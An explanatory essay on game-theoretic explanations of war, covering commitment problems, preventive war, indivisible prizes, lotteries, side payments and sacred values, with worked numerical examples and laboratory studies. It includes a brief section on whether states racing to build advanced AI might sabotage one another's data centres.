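0.6 × 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.355.

If A instead accepts a share x, the ruling faction expects x × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5x, so it insists on at least 0.71. B will concede no more than 0.68, so war follows, although A as a whole would be better off accepting anything above 0.48. The faction out of power could prevent the war by promising the ruling faction a larger share if it lost office, but would have no reason to keep that promise once in office itself.

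### When deterrence costs more than a fight

Even if power isn't shifting, an agent may prefer one war to paying for deterrence forever, as in McBride and Skaperdas's model. Powell adds that an attacker may be able to build up its forces first, while the other side keeps its own at their peacetime level.

Let A and B have combined resources of 1 in every round, and let m_A and m_B be the amounts they spend on arms. Let g be the difference between A's chance of winning if A builds up and attacks and its chance if B does. When both agents are very patient, at least one of them prefers to attack if

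d < m_A + m_B + (1 − d)g.

If each spends 0.05 on arms and a build-up gives no advantage (g = 0), the right side is 0.1, less than the 0.2 that war would destroy, so deterrence is worth its cost. If g = 0.15, the right side rises to 0.22 and peace fails.

Powell quotes a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower apparently thought the United States could deter a Soviet attack, but worried that paying for deterrence indefinitely would "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. The United States maintained its deterrent for decades without starting that war. The letter is evidence that a leader weighed war against the cost of indefinite deterrence, but not that this reasoning has caused a war.

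### How a preventive war can end without a conqueror

If A attacks because it can't trust B's promises, it is unclear why the two would ever make peace while both survive. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) regard this as a serious gap in the theory. They count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended short of total military victory. They argue that a satisfactory theory has to explain how fighting removes the problem that caused the war.

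They answer that fighting destroys what the agents could gain by continuing. Suppose A and B each have 30 and dispute a prize of 10. Each loses 6 in every battle. A surprise attack has a one-in-four chance of eliminating the victim, in which case the attacker takes everything that remains. If the victim survives, the two agents settle and split what remains equally.

With 70 at stake, a surprise attack is worth 0.25 × 58 + 0.75 × 29 = 36.25, while an equal division is worth 35. Neither agent can trust the other to hold back, so they fight. If both survive the battle, 58 remains. Another surprise attack would be worth 28.75, less than the 29 each would get from settling, so peace is now possible.

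Each agent ends up with 29, less than the 30 it would have kept by conceding the whole prize at the start. But conceding would not have brought peace, because the agent that conceded could then have gained by launching a surprise attack.

The victim could deter the first attack if it could commit to fighting one more battle before settling, because this would reduce the value of the attack to 31.75. But if both agents survive the attack, they would rather settle at once, so the threat isn't credible. Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that a large, rapid shift in power leads to war only if the agents are also unable to threaten a war that would last long enough to deter an attack.

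### Laboratory tests

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested Fearon's model on 72 students. In each pair, one player proposed how to divide a prize of one point. The other could accept the division or force a lottery that deducted 0.2 points from both players and awarded the winner every later prize. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 afterwards, so the responder had reason to force the lottery early. Tingley varied the probability that the game would continue after each round.

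When this probability was 0.7, rejecting the first offer was worth 2.13 points to the responder. Accepting was worth at most 1.56 if the proposer later exploited its strength, even when the responder got the whole first prize. When the probability was 0.3, rejecting was worth only 0.8, and an offer of 0.73 should have been enough to prevent a fight.

| Probability of another round | Predicted rejections of first offers | Actual rejections, all offers | Actual rejections, offers of at least half |
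|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 51% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 63% | 61% |

These results come from the students' second time through the whole set of opponents, when they had more experience. A longer expected future led to more fighting, as the model predicts, but the effect was much smaller than predicted. The evidence for a difference across all offers is also weak, because a gap this large in the predicted direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The evidence is stronger for offers of at least half.

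Low offers explain some of the fighting when the future was short. The students learned to offer more, averaging 0.63, up from 0.56 the first time through, but this was still below the 0.73 that responders should have demanded according to the model. Many responders were therefore right to reject what they received.

The experiment isolates the effect of the expected future, which is hard to measure outside a laboratory. But like McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, it can't show how often states face a commitment problem they can't solve.

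### Sabotage to prevent AI dominance

The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, creates a significant risk of war before one state succeeds. It attributes this risk to the two causes of war in Fearon's account, private information and especially commitment problems.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang were more hopeful in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that if a state tried to gain dominance through AI, a rival would sabotage the attempt with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. States that expected this response would not try. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

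Their argument differs from Powell's model, in which B grows stronger whether it wants to or not, because a state can decide whether to pursue dominance through AI. If A would detect the attempt in time and attack, B would expect only 6.4 from making it. B could do better by staying at its present strength and sharing the prizes. So the same incentive that produces a preventive war in Powell's model could prevent the shift in power in the AI case.

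This works only if A can observe what B is doing. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, objected that deterrence would require clearer red lines and better ways to detect when a state crosses them. If B can conceal its progress, it may hope to finish before A reacts. And if A can't distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary research, it may attack B even though B was holding back.

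Critics have also questioned whether sabotage would do lasting damage. In Powell's model, a fight settles who gets every later prize, but a sabotaged state can rebuild a data centre or move its work elsewhere. A might then have to repeat the sabotage indefinitely, which would make its position more like that of a state paying for permanent deterrence. Each attack would also risk retaliation and a wider war.

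When sabotage destroys less of the prize, the threat of it is more credible, but A is also more likely to attack over a small or doubtful advance. For example, if an attack reliably stopped B and destroyed only 2% of the prize, a very patient A would attack ahead of any rise in B's chance above about 0.02.

The size and speed of the shift are just as uncertain. If AI gave one state a decisive and permanent advantage within months, its rivals would have strong reasons to act first. They would have less reason if the advantage came gradually or if they could soon catch up. Powell's condition also assumes that both sides agree on how far power will shift, but rival governments may disagree widely about what a new AI system will be able to do.

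## How an all-or-nothing prize removes compromise

Before a preventive war, both sides may know of a way to divide the prize that they would prefer to fighting, but the rising side can't commit to keeping to it. If the prize is indivisible, no such division may exist. Under some assumptions, the two sides' interests are then completely opposed, so they would gain nothing from cooperating even if they could make binding promises.

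The argument has four premises:

- There are only two agents.
- Exactly one of them gets the prize in every outcome.
- Nothing else of value is at stake, apart from the cost of deciding who gets the prize.
- The agents can't change that cost.

Each agent's payoff can then take only two values, one for winning and one for losing. Suppose a throne is worth 50 to A and 8 to B, and each loses 2 in the contest whatever they do. A gets 48 by winning and −2 by losing, while B gets 6 or −2. Rescaling the payoffs doesn't alter the agents' situation, so we can add 2 to every payoff, then divide A's by 50 and B's by 8. Each agent now gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing, so their payoffs add up to 1 whoever wins.

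The same is true of lotteries. If A wins with probability q, A expects q and B expects 1 − q, which again add up to 1. Anything that makes A better off raises q and so makes B worse off. The contest also meets the general condition for a purely competitive game, because it has only two possible pairs of payoffs, and two points always lie on a straight line.

The throne is worth more to A, but that makes no difference because A has nothing else to offer B for it. The agents' attitudes to risk don't matter either, because when there is no outcome between winning and losing, a cautious agent and a reckless one both want the highest possible chance of winning.

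### What a divisible prize would add

Attitudes to risk matter once the agents can divide the prize. Suppose the prize is a province and each agent's payoff is the square root of its share, so that each extra acre adds less than the one before. Half the province is then worth about 0.71 to each agent, while a coin toss for all of it is worth only 0.5 on average. These cautious agents therefore both prefer an even split, but they lose this option if the province can't be divided.

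If each agent's payoff equals its share of the prize, half the prize is worth no more than a fair coin toss for all of it. A contest that destroys nothing is constant-sum even when the prize can be divided, so making the prize indivisible removes no compromise that both agents would prefer to the contest.

Agents who like risk would even welcome indivisibility. If the payoff were the square of the share, half the prize would be worth 0.25, while a coin toss for all of it would be worth 0.5 on average, so both agents would prefer the toss. Fearon assumes that states do not seek risk, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception. He compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler, who accepts one gamble after another even though the expected result is the loss of state and regime.

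How much the agents lose when they can't divide the prize therefore depends on how cautious they are and on what the contest destroys. If A would win with probability 0.6, these are the shares for A that leave neither agent worse off than the contest would:

| Each agent's payoff | Contest destroys nothing | Contest destroys a fifth of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to its share | 0.6 only | 0.48 to 0.68 |
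| Square root of its share | 0.36 to 0.84 | 0.29 to 0.87 |

In the bottom row, for example, A values a 60% chance of the whole at 0.6. It would settle for a certain share of 0.36, which it values equally because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. Fearon notes that risk-averse states have peaceful agreements they prefer to war even if fighting would do them no harm.

### Relaxing the premises

Few real contests meet all four premises. When there are three agents, two of them can usually gain by working together, as when the three divide something by majority vote. Even when there are only two agents, they can have a common interest in some contests.

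Suppose A and B can change how much of the prize their fight destroys. If it destroys a fifth and A has a 60% chance of winning, they expect 0.48 and 0.32. If they limited their weapons so that the fight destroyed only a tenth and A's chance stayed the same, they would expect 0.54 and 0.36. Both would be better off, although one would still get all that remained of the prize and the other nothing. But if every possible contest destroyed a fifth, the winner would always get 0.8 and the loser 0. We could rescale these payoffs to 1 and 0, so the agents' interests would again be wholly opposed.

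If a fight might destroy the prize, both agents could end up with nothing, so before the fight both want to make this less likely. But an agent that is certain to lose has no reason to spare the prize, because it gets nothing either way. In the biblical story, two women claim the same child, and King Solomon proposes to cut it in half. One woman agrees, which makes sense if she cares only about having the child and expects to lose it. The other offers to give the child up because she also cares whether it lives.

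The agents can trade if they also have other goods. Suppose a throne is worth 1 to each agent, and A has a 0.6 chance of winning it. A also owns an estate worth 0.1 to A and 0.3 to B. If A gives B the estate and B lets A's chance rise to 0.8, A gains 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and B gains 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Fearon thinks states can usually make such trades, since most disputes involve several issues.

Repeating the contest does not always make compromise possible. Suppose a new indivisible prize arrives in every round. If both agents are risk-neutral and share the same discount factor δ, their payoffs add up to 1 in each round and to 1/(1 − δ) over all rounds, so the whole series is also constant-sum. Risk-averse agents can both benefit from splitting the prizes between them, much as they would from sharing one divisible prize.

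Agents who differ in patience can also gain from cooperating. Suppose there are two successive prizes, and A values the second half as much as the first, while B values them equally. If they toss a coin for each prize, A expects 0.75 and B expects 1. If A takes the first and B the second, both get 1, so A gains and B loses nothing. They cannot make this trade if whoever wins the first prize becomes strong enough to take every later one, because they are then competing for the whole series at once.

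### Fearon's argument from indivisibility

Fearon considered indivisibility as a possible cause of war between rational states. In his model, a peaceful settlement gives A a share x of the prize and B the rest. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and the costs of war are c_A for A and c_B for B. A therefore expects p − c_A from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − c_B. Both prefer peace when x is between p − c_A and p + c_B, which is the bargaining range.

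He illustrates this with two people who can either divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for it, with an even chance of winning. The fight is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

In the running example, c_A is 0.12 and c_B is 0.08, so the bargaining range goes from 0.48 to 0.68. If the prize is indivisible, the only possible settlements are x = 1 and x = 0, which are both outside the range. A expects 0.48 from fighting and B expects 0.32, so whichever agent is left with nothing would rather fight. This seems to leave the agents no peaceful alternative, although Powell later replied that both would prefer a costless lottery with the same odds to fighting.

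Fearon's argument also covers prizes that the agents can divide only into large pieces. In the running example, the bargaining range is always as wide as the fraction d that a fight would destroy, whatever each side's chance of winning. With d = 0.2, a prize made of five equal pieces therefore always has a division in the range. Two equal pieces are enough when A's chance of winning is 0.6, because an even split lies between 0.48 and 0.68, but not when A's chance is 0.8 and the range is 0.64 to 0.84. The less a fight destroys, the more finely the agents may need to divide the prize. Fearon writes that rational states might fight over such an issue if the costs of war are small and they are unlucky.

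At the other extreme, war may be so costly that one side concedes the whole prize. For an indivisible prize to lead to war by ruling out compromise, both sides must expect more from fighting than from conceding. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, the lecture slides mentioned earlier, slightly overstates the case in saying that war results if a good is indivisible and worth more than the bargaining range. Suppose that in the $100 example one person has a 90% chance of winning. The other expects $10 − $20 = −$10 from a fight and would rather give up the whole sum, even though the bargaining range is only $40 wide.

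If fighting cost each person $60 and their chances were even, each would rather concede than fight, but would also prefer that the other concede. They could still end up fighting if both held out too long.

Fearon thought indivisibility could logically cause war, but found it a less convincing explanation than private information or commitment problems. He gave two examples of issues that might not allow compromise, abortion in domestic politics and the choice of a king for Spain in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and said that neither was wholly convincing. He believed that issues are often indivisible in practice, but usually because of domestic politics or other factors rather than the issue itself.

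### Where indivisibility comes from

Some prizes, unlike Solomon's child, keep part of their value when divided, and agents may still do better by dividing them than by fighting. Suppose that dividing the prize destroys a fraction s of it, and that A and B share the rest in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4. If s is below 0.2, A's share of 0.6(1 − s) is more than the 0.48 it expects from fighting, and the same limit applies to B. The agents therefore prefer division whenever it destroys less than a fight would. For example, rivals would split a farm that loses a tenth of its value when divided if the alternative would destroy a fifth of it, but not if they could settle the matter in court for 2% of its value.

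Rules can also make a prize indivisible by allowing only one winner, as most monarchies and presidencies do. A dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Fearon remarks that probably nobody thought of having the two candidates take turns as king, which would have broken too many conventions to work within Spain. But conventions differ between countries and periods. Ancient Sparta, for instance, had two kings at once.

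In other cases, the agents can divide what they are competing for but not the benefit they want from it. Suppose two shareholders each own 49% of a company and compete for the remaining 2%. They could take 1% each, but then neither would have a majority. This split works well if they mainly want dividends, which are proportional to shares. But if they mainly want control, it gives neither of them what they want and may leave the company unable to make decisions.

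Land is physically divisible, yet people often refuse to divide it. Toft (2001), in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, attributes this to how states and ethnic groups think about territory. An ethnic group may see its homeland as part of its identity and believe it must control the whole area to preserve its language, culture and religion. A state may refuse to give up even worthless land because it fears setting a precedent. In Toft's theory, war is likely when a minority demands independence and the state regards the territory as indivisible. If either condition is missing, the two sides can reach a deal.

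Fear of setting a precedent can make a state value land much more than it otherwise would. Suppose a region is worth 1 to a government, and letting it go would raise the chance of losing each of twenty similar regions by 5 percentage points. The government's expected loss is then 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2. Half of this loss comes from what other groups would conclude from the concession, so the government might accept a compromise if it could convince them that this case was exceptional.

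Toft compares Russia's dealings with Tatarstan and Chechnya between 1991 and 1994. Russia feared setting a precedent in both regions. Tatarstan sought greater autonomy and reached a peaceful settlement, while Chechnya demanded independence and Russia went to war. Toft attributes the different demands to where people lived. The Chechens were concentrated in their homeland, which made a bid for independence more feasible and more legitimate, whereas the Tatars were dispersed.

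The comparison supports the theory, but two cases can't rule out other explanations. For example, Russian territory surrounds Tatarstan, while Chechnya borders Georgia, so independence would have been more practical for Chechnya regardless of where the two peoples lived. Tatarstan's autonomy also suggests that a state and a region can compromise over land without drawing a new border, by dividing the powers of government.

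A common response to arguments like Toft's is that the state could offer something else in return for the land. For this reason, Game Theory 101's *Issue Indivisibility* treats indivisibility as a cause of war in theory but not in practice. Toft objects that we would still have to explain why some groups accept such offers and others, such as the Chechens, refuse them.

### Can a claim become divisible again?

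If indivisibility depends on what people believe or say, it may be possible to change it. Fearon observes that rulers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries traded territory more easily than later leaders could, partly because the rise of nationalism made such trades unpopular at home. Land can therefore become harder to divide without changing physically.

Stacie Goddard attributes this kind of change to the arguments politicians use. In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), she argues that they choose justifications for their claims to gain an advantage in negotiations, but that these justifications can have unintended effects. An argument that appeals to some groups and alienates others may lock a politician into a position that the other side can't recognise as legitimate. Goddard concludes that Ulster, in the north of Ireland, became indivisible as politicians competed for support over whether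 Ireland should govern itself, and that this outcome was not inevitable.

Goddard (2010), in *How Northern Ireland Became Divisible (and Why Jerusalem Has Not)*, blames Ulster's indivisibility for almost a century of conflict. Unionists and nationalists had each claimed the territory outright, but they eventually compromised in the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. Under the agreement, they share power in Northern Ireland, and the territory stays in the United Kingdom unless a majority votes to leave.

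Ron Hassner, who studies disputes over holy places, argues that competition for sacred space leads to conflicts that negotiation can't resolve, because believers see the space as indivisible. According to Powell, Hassner has also argued that the longer a territorial dispute lasts, the more people see the territory as indivisible. If so, waiting for attitudes to soften may make a settlement harder.

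In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, Sosis replies that Hassner and others treat sacred land too much like other sacred things. Sosis agrees that things with definite boundaries, such as a temple or a holy book, are generally indivisible. But people's idea of a sacred land is usually abstract and may not match the land on a map. Believers can insist that the idea remain whole while accepting changes to who governs the territory.

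Sosis gives the example of Gaza, which successive Israeli governments from 1972 declared to be eternally united with Israel. Israel nonetheless transferred governance of Gaza to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and dismantled its settlements there in 2005. This is good evidence that a government can give up land it has called inseparable, but weaker evidence that such concessions bring peace, because Israel and armed groups in Gaza have fought several wars since then.

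Toft doubts that it matters whether indivisibility is natural or created by people, arguing in a passage quoted by Sosis that both work the same way unless people can easily change what they have created. In a crisis lasting a few weeks, a claim that would take decades to soften blocks compromise as much as a prize that is worthless in pieces. But the difference does matter to politicians early in a dispute, when they can still avoid describing their claims in ways that rule out compromise.

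### Why only one agent can be the strongest

A and B can divide strength between them in many ways. But if both want to be the strongest, no division can satisfy them both, because A is the strongest only if B is weaker.

Agents who cared only about being the stronger one would not even share an interest in avoiding destruction. Suppose A has a strength of 10 and B has 8, and a war would reduce them to 5 and 4. A would still be stronger, so neither agent would mind the loss. If they cared about the size of the gap instead, A would object to the war and B would welcome it, because A's lead would shrink from 2 to 1.

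Most agents presumably want to be the strongest because it helps them get other things, such as security or wealth. The more a small lead is worth, the more their contest resembles one for an indivisible prize. In the model described earlier, where shares are proportional to strength raised to a power m, if A has a strength of 10 and its rival has 8, A gets 56% of the prize when m = 1 and 90% when m = 10. The prize may still be divisible in principle when m = 10, but the competition for strength splits it almost as unevenly as if it were indivisible. Since these agents care about the prize itself, they still have a common interest in not destroying it.

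Equal strength can serve as a compromise if the agents value it enough. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty, which set equal limits on their long-range nuclear launchers, though the United States never ratified it. Suppose two agents each assign a value of 1 to being stronger, 0 to being weaker and 0.8 to being equal, because they fear domination more than they want to dominate. Both would then prefer guaranteed equality to an even chance of being stronger or weaker. If equality were worth only 0.5 to each, neither would prefer it to that even chance.

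Supreme political authority is also hard to divide. *On the Indivisibility of Sovereignty* quotes the French jurist Cardin Le Bret, who wrote in 1632 that sovereignty was no more divisible than a geometrical point. If sovereignty means the highest authority in a territory, two rulers can't each have authority over the other. They can still divide the work of governing, for example by giving one control of the army and the other control of the courts. That might satisfy them if they want particular powers, but not if each wants the final say when they disagree.

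## Lotteries, side payments and turns, and why they can fail

In Fearon's argument from indivisibility, A and B have three options: they can fight, A can have the prize, or B can have it. Powell replied that they could also draw lots. A fight over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, because each agent wins it with some probability, but the fighting also causes losses. A draw with the same odds would avoid those losses.

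### A draw in place of a fight

In the running example, a fight gives A a 60% chance of winning a prize that has lost a fifth of its value. A lottery with the same odds keeps the prize whole, which raises A's expected payoff from 0.48 to 0.6 and B's from 0.32 to 0.4. Both gain from cooperating, even though one will still get everything and the other nothing, so the contest is not purely competitive if a lottery is possible. The argument that all-or-nothing prizes produce complete opposition depends on the assumption that the agents can't change how much value is lost in deciding who wins, and a lottery prevents that loss.

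The odds of the draw can differ from those of the fight. If A wins the draw with probability q, both agents prefer it to fighting when q is between 0.48 and 0.68, which is also the bargaining range for a prize they can divide. Claimants to a throne they can't share can still divide the chance of getting it as finely as they like. A fair coin is just good enough for A here, but if A's chance of winning a fight were 0.65, the fight would be worth 0.52 to A, who would then insist on better than even odds.

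A draw that matches the odds of winning a war has the advantage of suiting agents with any attitude to risk. Fearon had suggested that leaders who like risk might prefer war to every peaceful bargain, but Powell pointed out that a draw offers them the same gamble with a larger prize.

For both agents to accept a lottery instead of a fight, they need to agree roughly on who would win. Suppose a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize, and A and B each believe they have a 70% chance of winning. Each then values the fight at 56% of the prize, and no lottery can give both of them a 56% chance. With this level of destruction, an acceptable lottery exists only if their two estimates add up to 125% or less. Powell sets this difficulty aside by assuming that both sides have the same information.

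### Payments and turns

One agent can take the prize and compensate the other instead of holding a draw. If A takes it and pays B y, A keeps 1 − y. A prefers this to fighting if y is below 0.52, and B prefers it if y is above 0.32, so any payment in between benefits both. Both also gain if B takes the prize and pays A between 0.48 and 0.68.

A payment can be better than a draw when one agent values the prize more. Suppose the prize is worth 1 to A but only 0.5 to B. A draw that A has a 60% chance of winning is worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B. If A instead takes the prize and pays B 0.3, A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3, so both do better. The draw is worse because it might give the prize to B, who values it less.

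Side payments fail if A has nothing else that B values, or if B regards the offer as an insult. They can also fail because of timing. A claimant to a throne may own little before the coronation and can only promise to pay out of future taxes. Once he is securely king, he has little reason to keep that promise. If A pays in advance, B can keep the money and fight anyway.

Instalments can solve the timing problem when the prize yields a benefit of 1 in every round. Suppose A pays B at the start of each round, and a fight would settle who holds the prize from then on but reduce its value by a fifth. B could take one payment and then attack, but would lose all the later payments. At δ = 0.9, B does better by keeping the peace if each payment is at least 0.36, and A does better by continuing to pay if each payment is at most 0.52. Neither needs to trust the other, provided that their chances of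 winning a fight stay the same.

Taking turns doesn't require any other wealth. If A holds the prize in the first round, B in the second, and so on, A's share of the total value is

1/(1 + δ) = 1/1.9 = 0.53,

and B's is 0.47. Both shares are larger than what the agents could expect from fighting at the start.

But A has a reason to break this agreement as soon as its first turn ends. B's turn is next, so A's share of the remaining value is 0.474, less than the 0.48 it expects from a fight. A would keep to the agreement only if δ were at least 0.923. The agents can fix this by switching turns twice as often, which shortens the wait for each turn and raises A's lowest share to 0.487.

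Shorter turns may not help if holding the prize makes an agent stronger. Suppose A's first turn raises its chance of winning a fight from 0.6 to 0.7, as holding a fortress or a presidential palace might. A can then expect 0.56 of the remaining value from a fight, so it refuses to leave. B would expect only 0.24 from a fight at that point, so it prefers to fight at the outset, when it can expect 0.32.

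### When the loser accepts the draw

A simpler weakness of a lottery is that the loser can still fight. In the *Iliad*, the Greeks and Trojans swear that a duel between Menelaus and Paris will decide who gets Helen. Menelaus outfights Paris, but a Trojan archer shoots Menelaus before the Trojans hand Helen over, and the war resumes.

If fighting destroys only a fraction of the prize, the loser of a lottery always does better by fighting than by accepting the result. Even if B had a 1% chance of winning the fight, and the fight would destroy nine-tenths of the prize, B would expect to get 0.001 of the prize's original value, which is still more than nothing.

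The loser of the draw may accept the result if fighting also imposes a fixed loss on both sides, such as lives or money, whoever wins. Suppose each agent loses k by fighting and the prize, worth 1, stays intact. The loser's expected payoff from fighting is then its chance of winning minus k, so it accepts the result only if k is at least as large as that chance.

| Cost of fighting to each agent | A's payoff from fighting after losing the draw | B's payoff from fighting after losing the draw | What happens without a draw |
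|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Both would rather fight than concede |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | B concedes |
| 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.3 | Each would concede if sure the other would fight |

The bottom row is the only one where both agents would accept the result of a draw without enforcement, whoever wins. There, the draw settles who should give way, which helps them avoid a fight that neither wants. In the middle row, A has no reason to agree to a draw because it can get the prize without one. In the top row, indivisibility rules out a peaceful award of the prize, and whichever agent lost a draw would fight.

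Repetition can make a draw hold even when a fight would be worthwhile in a single round. Suppose a new indivisible prize arrives in every round, and a fight settles only who gets that round's prize. The agents hold a draw each time, but if a loser ever fights, they fight over every prize from then on. If A loses a draw, it can get 0.48 by fighting now, but it then gives up 0.12 in every later round. A therefore accepts the result if

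0.12 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.48,

which is true when δ is at least 0.8. B faces the same threshold, since it would gain 0.32 now and lose 0.08 a round. In general, δ must be at least 1 − d, whatever the odds. The more a fight would destroy, the less patient the agents need to be. Two firms that compete for contracts every month may therefore be able to rely on coin tosses, while two princes who want the same throne for life can't.

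### Is indivisibility a separate cause of war?

Powell concluded that indivisibility is not a separate explanation of war. Because war harms both sides, there is always some agreement that both prefer to fighting, even if the prize is indivisible. When they fight anyway, it is because they can't commit to that agreement. He therefore counted two rationalist explanations of war, private information and commitment problems. He was arguing against a growing literature on indivisibility, including work by Toft, Goddard and Hassner, but he accepted that states may bargain harder over some issues than others.

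His argument shows that indivisibility can't cause a war by itself, though it can still contribute to one. Suppose both agents' strength is constant and they agree on the odds. If they can divide the prize, a split of 0.6 to 0.4 needs no enforcement, because each agent's share is worth more than a fight. If they can't divide it but can bind themselves to an agreement, they can hold a lottery. They have to fight only if they can neither divide the prize nor make a binding agreement. A mediator could therefore prevent the war by finding a way to divide the prize or by guaranteeing the result of a lottery.

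This commitment problem also differs from the one behind preventive war, where a promise fails because power shifts. In a lottery, neither side becomes stronger, but the agent that loses the draw no longer has anything to gain from keeping the agreement.

Monica Toft argues that time horizons matter as well. In her view, indivisibility and time horizons may explain a significant part of the violence since the Cold War, including Russia's two wars in Chechnya, but political scientists have given both too little theoretical attention. Nationalism and religion can encourage people to think about an endless future, and people who do so may consider one generation's losses small compared with a permanent gain.

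The contest between A and B shows how this could make agreement harder. Suppose a war would make the prize worthless for two rounds, after which it would recover fully. At δ = 0.9, the war destroys 19% of the prize's total value, and both sides will accept a draw if A's chance of winning it falls within a range 0.19 wide. At δ = 0.99, the war destroys only 2% and the range shrinks to 0.02. A draw acceptable to both then exists only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning the war add up to no more than 102%, so even slight overconfidence could lead to war.

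The best reply on Powell's behalf is that both sides still prefer some agreements to war, even if the range of those agreements is narrow. However patient the agents are, both would prefer a binding lottery to a war with the same odds. A long horizon may make the commitment problem worse, since the loser has unlimited time to try again. But a group that expects to exist forever can also wait, and may accept a truce that it would reject if this were its last chance.

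### Sacred values

Side payments can also fail when people hold sacred values, which they refuse to trade for material benefits. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. They asked about hypothetical peace deals involving compromises over land, Jerusalem, the refugees' right of return, or recognition of the other side's claims. All participants opposed compromise on these issues, but some said they would reject any trade, however much it benefited their people. These moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

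The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of a deal. In one experiment, the basic version created two states but required Palestinians to give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. In the second version, Israel would also pay each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. In the third, Israel would not pay but would formally declare that it was giving up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank.

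Material benefits reduced opposition among participants who weren't absolutists, as most economists would expect, but increased anger and support for violence among absolutists. Some versions offered a life free of violence instead of money, and absolutists objected to these more strongly too.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. When Israel made one, the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half. When the Palestinians made one, the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers fell by three-quarters. Participants didn't seem to think the concession made the deal more likely to succeed, so greater confidence in the deal doesn't explain why they were less hostile to it.

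These experiments are good evidence against assuming that a large enough payment can always settle a dispute, because some people find an agreement worse when it includes a payment. They are weaker evidence that no agreement is possible. The deals were hypothetical, so participants could express outrage without giving anything up, and those who disliked a deal might still have preferred it to war.

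The effect of symbolic concessions also supports Powell's side of the argument. A side payment is anything of value given to the agent that goes without the prize, so an apology can be one. In a 2006 interview quoted by Ginges and colleagues, Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader and government spokesman, said that Israel should apologise for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948, and that they could then talk about negotiating over the right of return. *Reframing Sacred Values*, which combines surveys of the three groups with interviews of leaders, also suggests how presenting an issue differently can help negotiators overcome such barriers.

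But some people may value fighting itself. According to *What Sustains Wars*, Ramadan Shallah, the leader of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, told interviewers in 2009 that his group had a sacred duty to fight and that he would never accept Israel's existence. The article argues that business-like negotiation would probably fail with the most committed fighters, and that programmes to buy them off could backfire.

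This goes further than the evidence on payments because it questions Powell's premise that fighting brings a net loss. Suppose B gets a satisfaction of 0.1 from having fought, whether it wins or loses. A fight is then worth 0.42 to B, more than the 0.4 it would expect from a lottery with the same odds. The agents can still agree on a lottery that gives A between a 48% and a 58% chance of winning. They run out of acceptable lotteries only when B's satisfaction exceeds 0.2, the amount the fight would destroy. Some fighters may well get that much satisfaction from fighting, but a population that has to live through the war may not.

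People with sacred values might also refuse to hold a lottery, since letting chance decide who controls a holy city could seem as offensive as selling it. Ginges and colleagues didn't test this.

### Experiments with coin tosses

People sometimes leave valuable indivisible prizes to chance. *When Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2013) gives the example of Sotheby's and Christie's, which played rock-paper-scissors for a contract to sell art worth $17.8 million. The loser couldn't contest the result by force, because the owner of the art decided who got the contract.

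To find out when rivals would agree to such a draw, Kimbrough and colleagues ran an experiment with 180 students. Pairs competed for a prize of 100 by spending money, and spending more raised a player's chance of winning. One player in each pair was stronger, so each unit that player spent counted for more. In some sessions, the two players could first agree to a binding toss of a fair coin for the prize.

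| | Strengths of 3 to 2 | Strengths of 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger player's expected payoff from fighting | 36 | 64 |
| Weaker player's expected payoff from fighting | 16 | 4 |
| Each player's expected payoff from the toss | 50 | 50 |
| Predicted rate of conflict | 0% | 100% |
| Actual rate of conflict | 40% | 63% |

The stronger player's expected payoff from fighting is 100 times the square of its chance of winning, so it should refuse a fair toss if that chance exceeds about 71%. Players with an 80% chance of winning refused more often than those with a 60% chance, but the difference was much smaller than predicted. The weaker players usually agreed to the toss. Having the option of a toss raised the pairs' combined earnings from 44.9 to 75.8 when their strengths were similar, and from 54.8 to 76.1 when they weren't.

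Mistakes may explain part of the gap between the predictions and the results, since the predicted rates of conflict were 0% and 100% and any error would move the observed rate away from them. The stronger player also gained only 14 by choosing correctly in either case. Players in the unequal pairs moved closer to the prediction with experience, as the stronger players chose to fight more often.

A much stronger player has little reason to accept a fair coin flip, but might accept one weighted in their favor. When one player was four times as strong as the other, both would have done better with a draw than by fighting if it gave the stronger player between a 64% and a 96% chance of winning. Kimbrough and colleagues note that a suitable weighted coin always exists, but they tested only a fair one.

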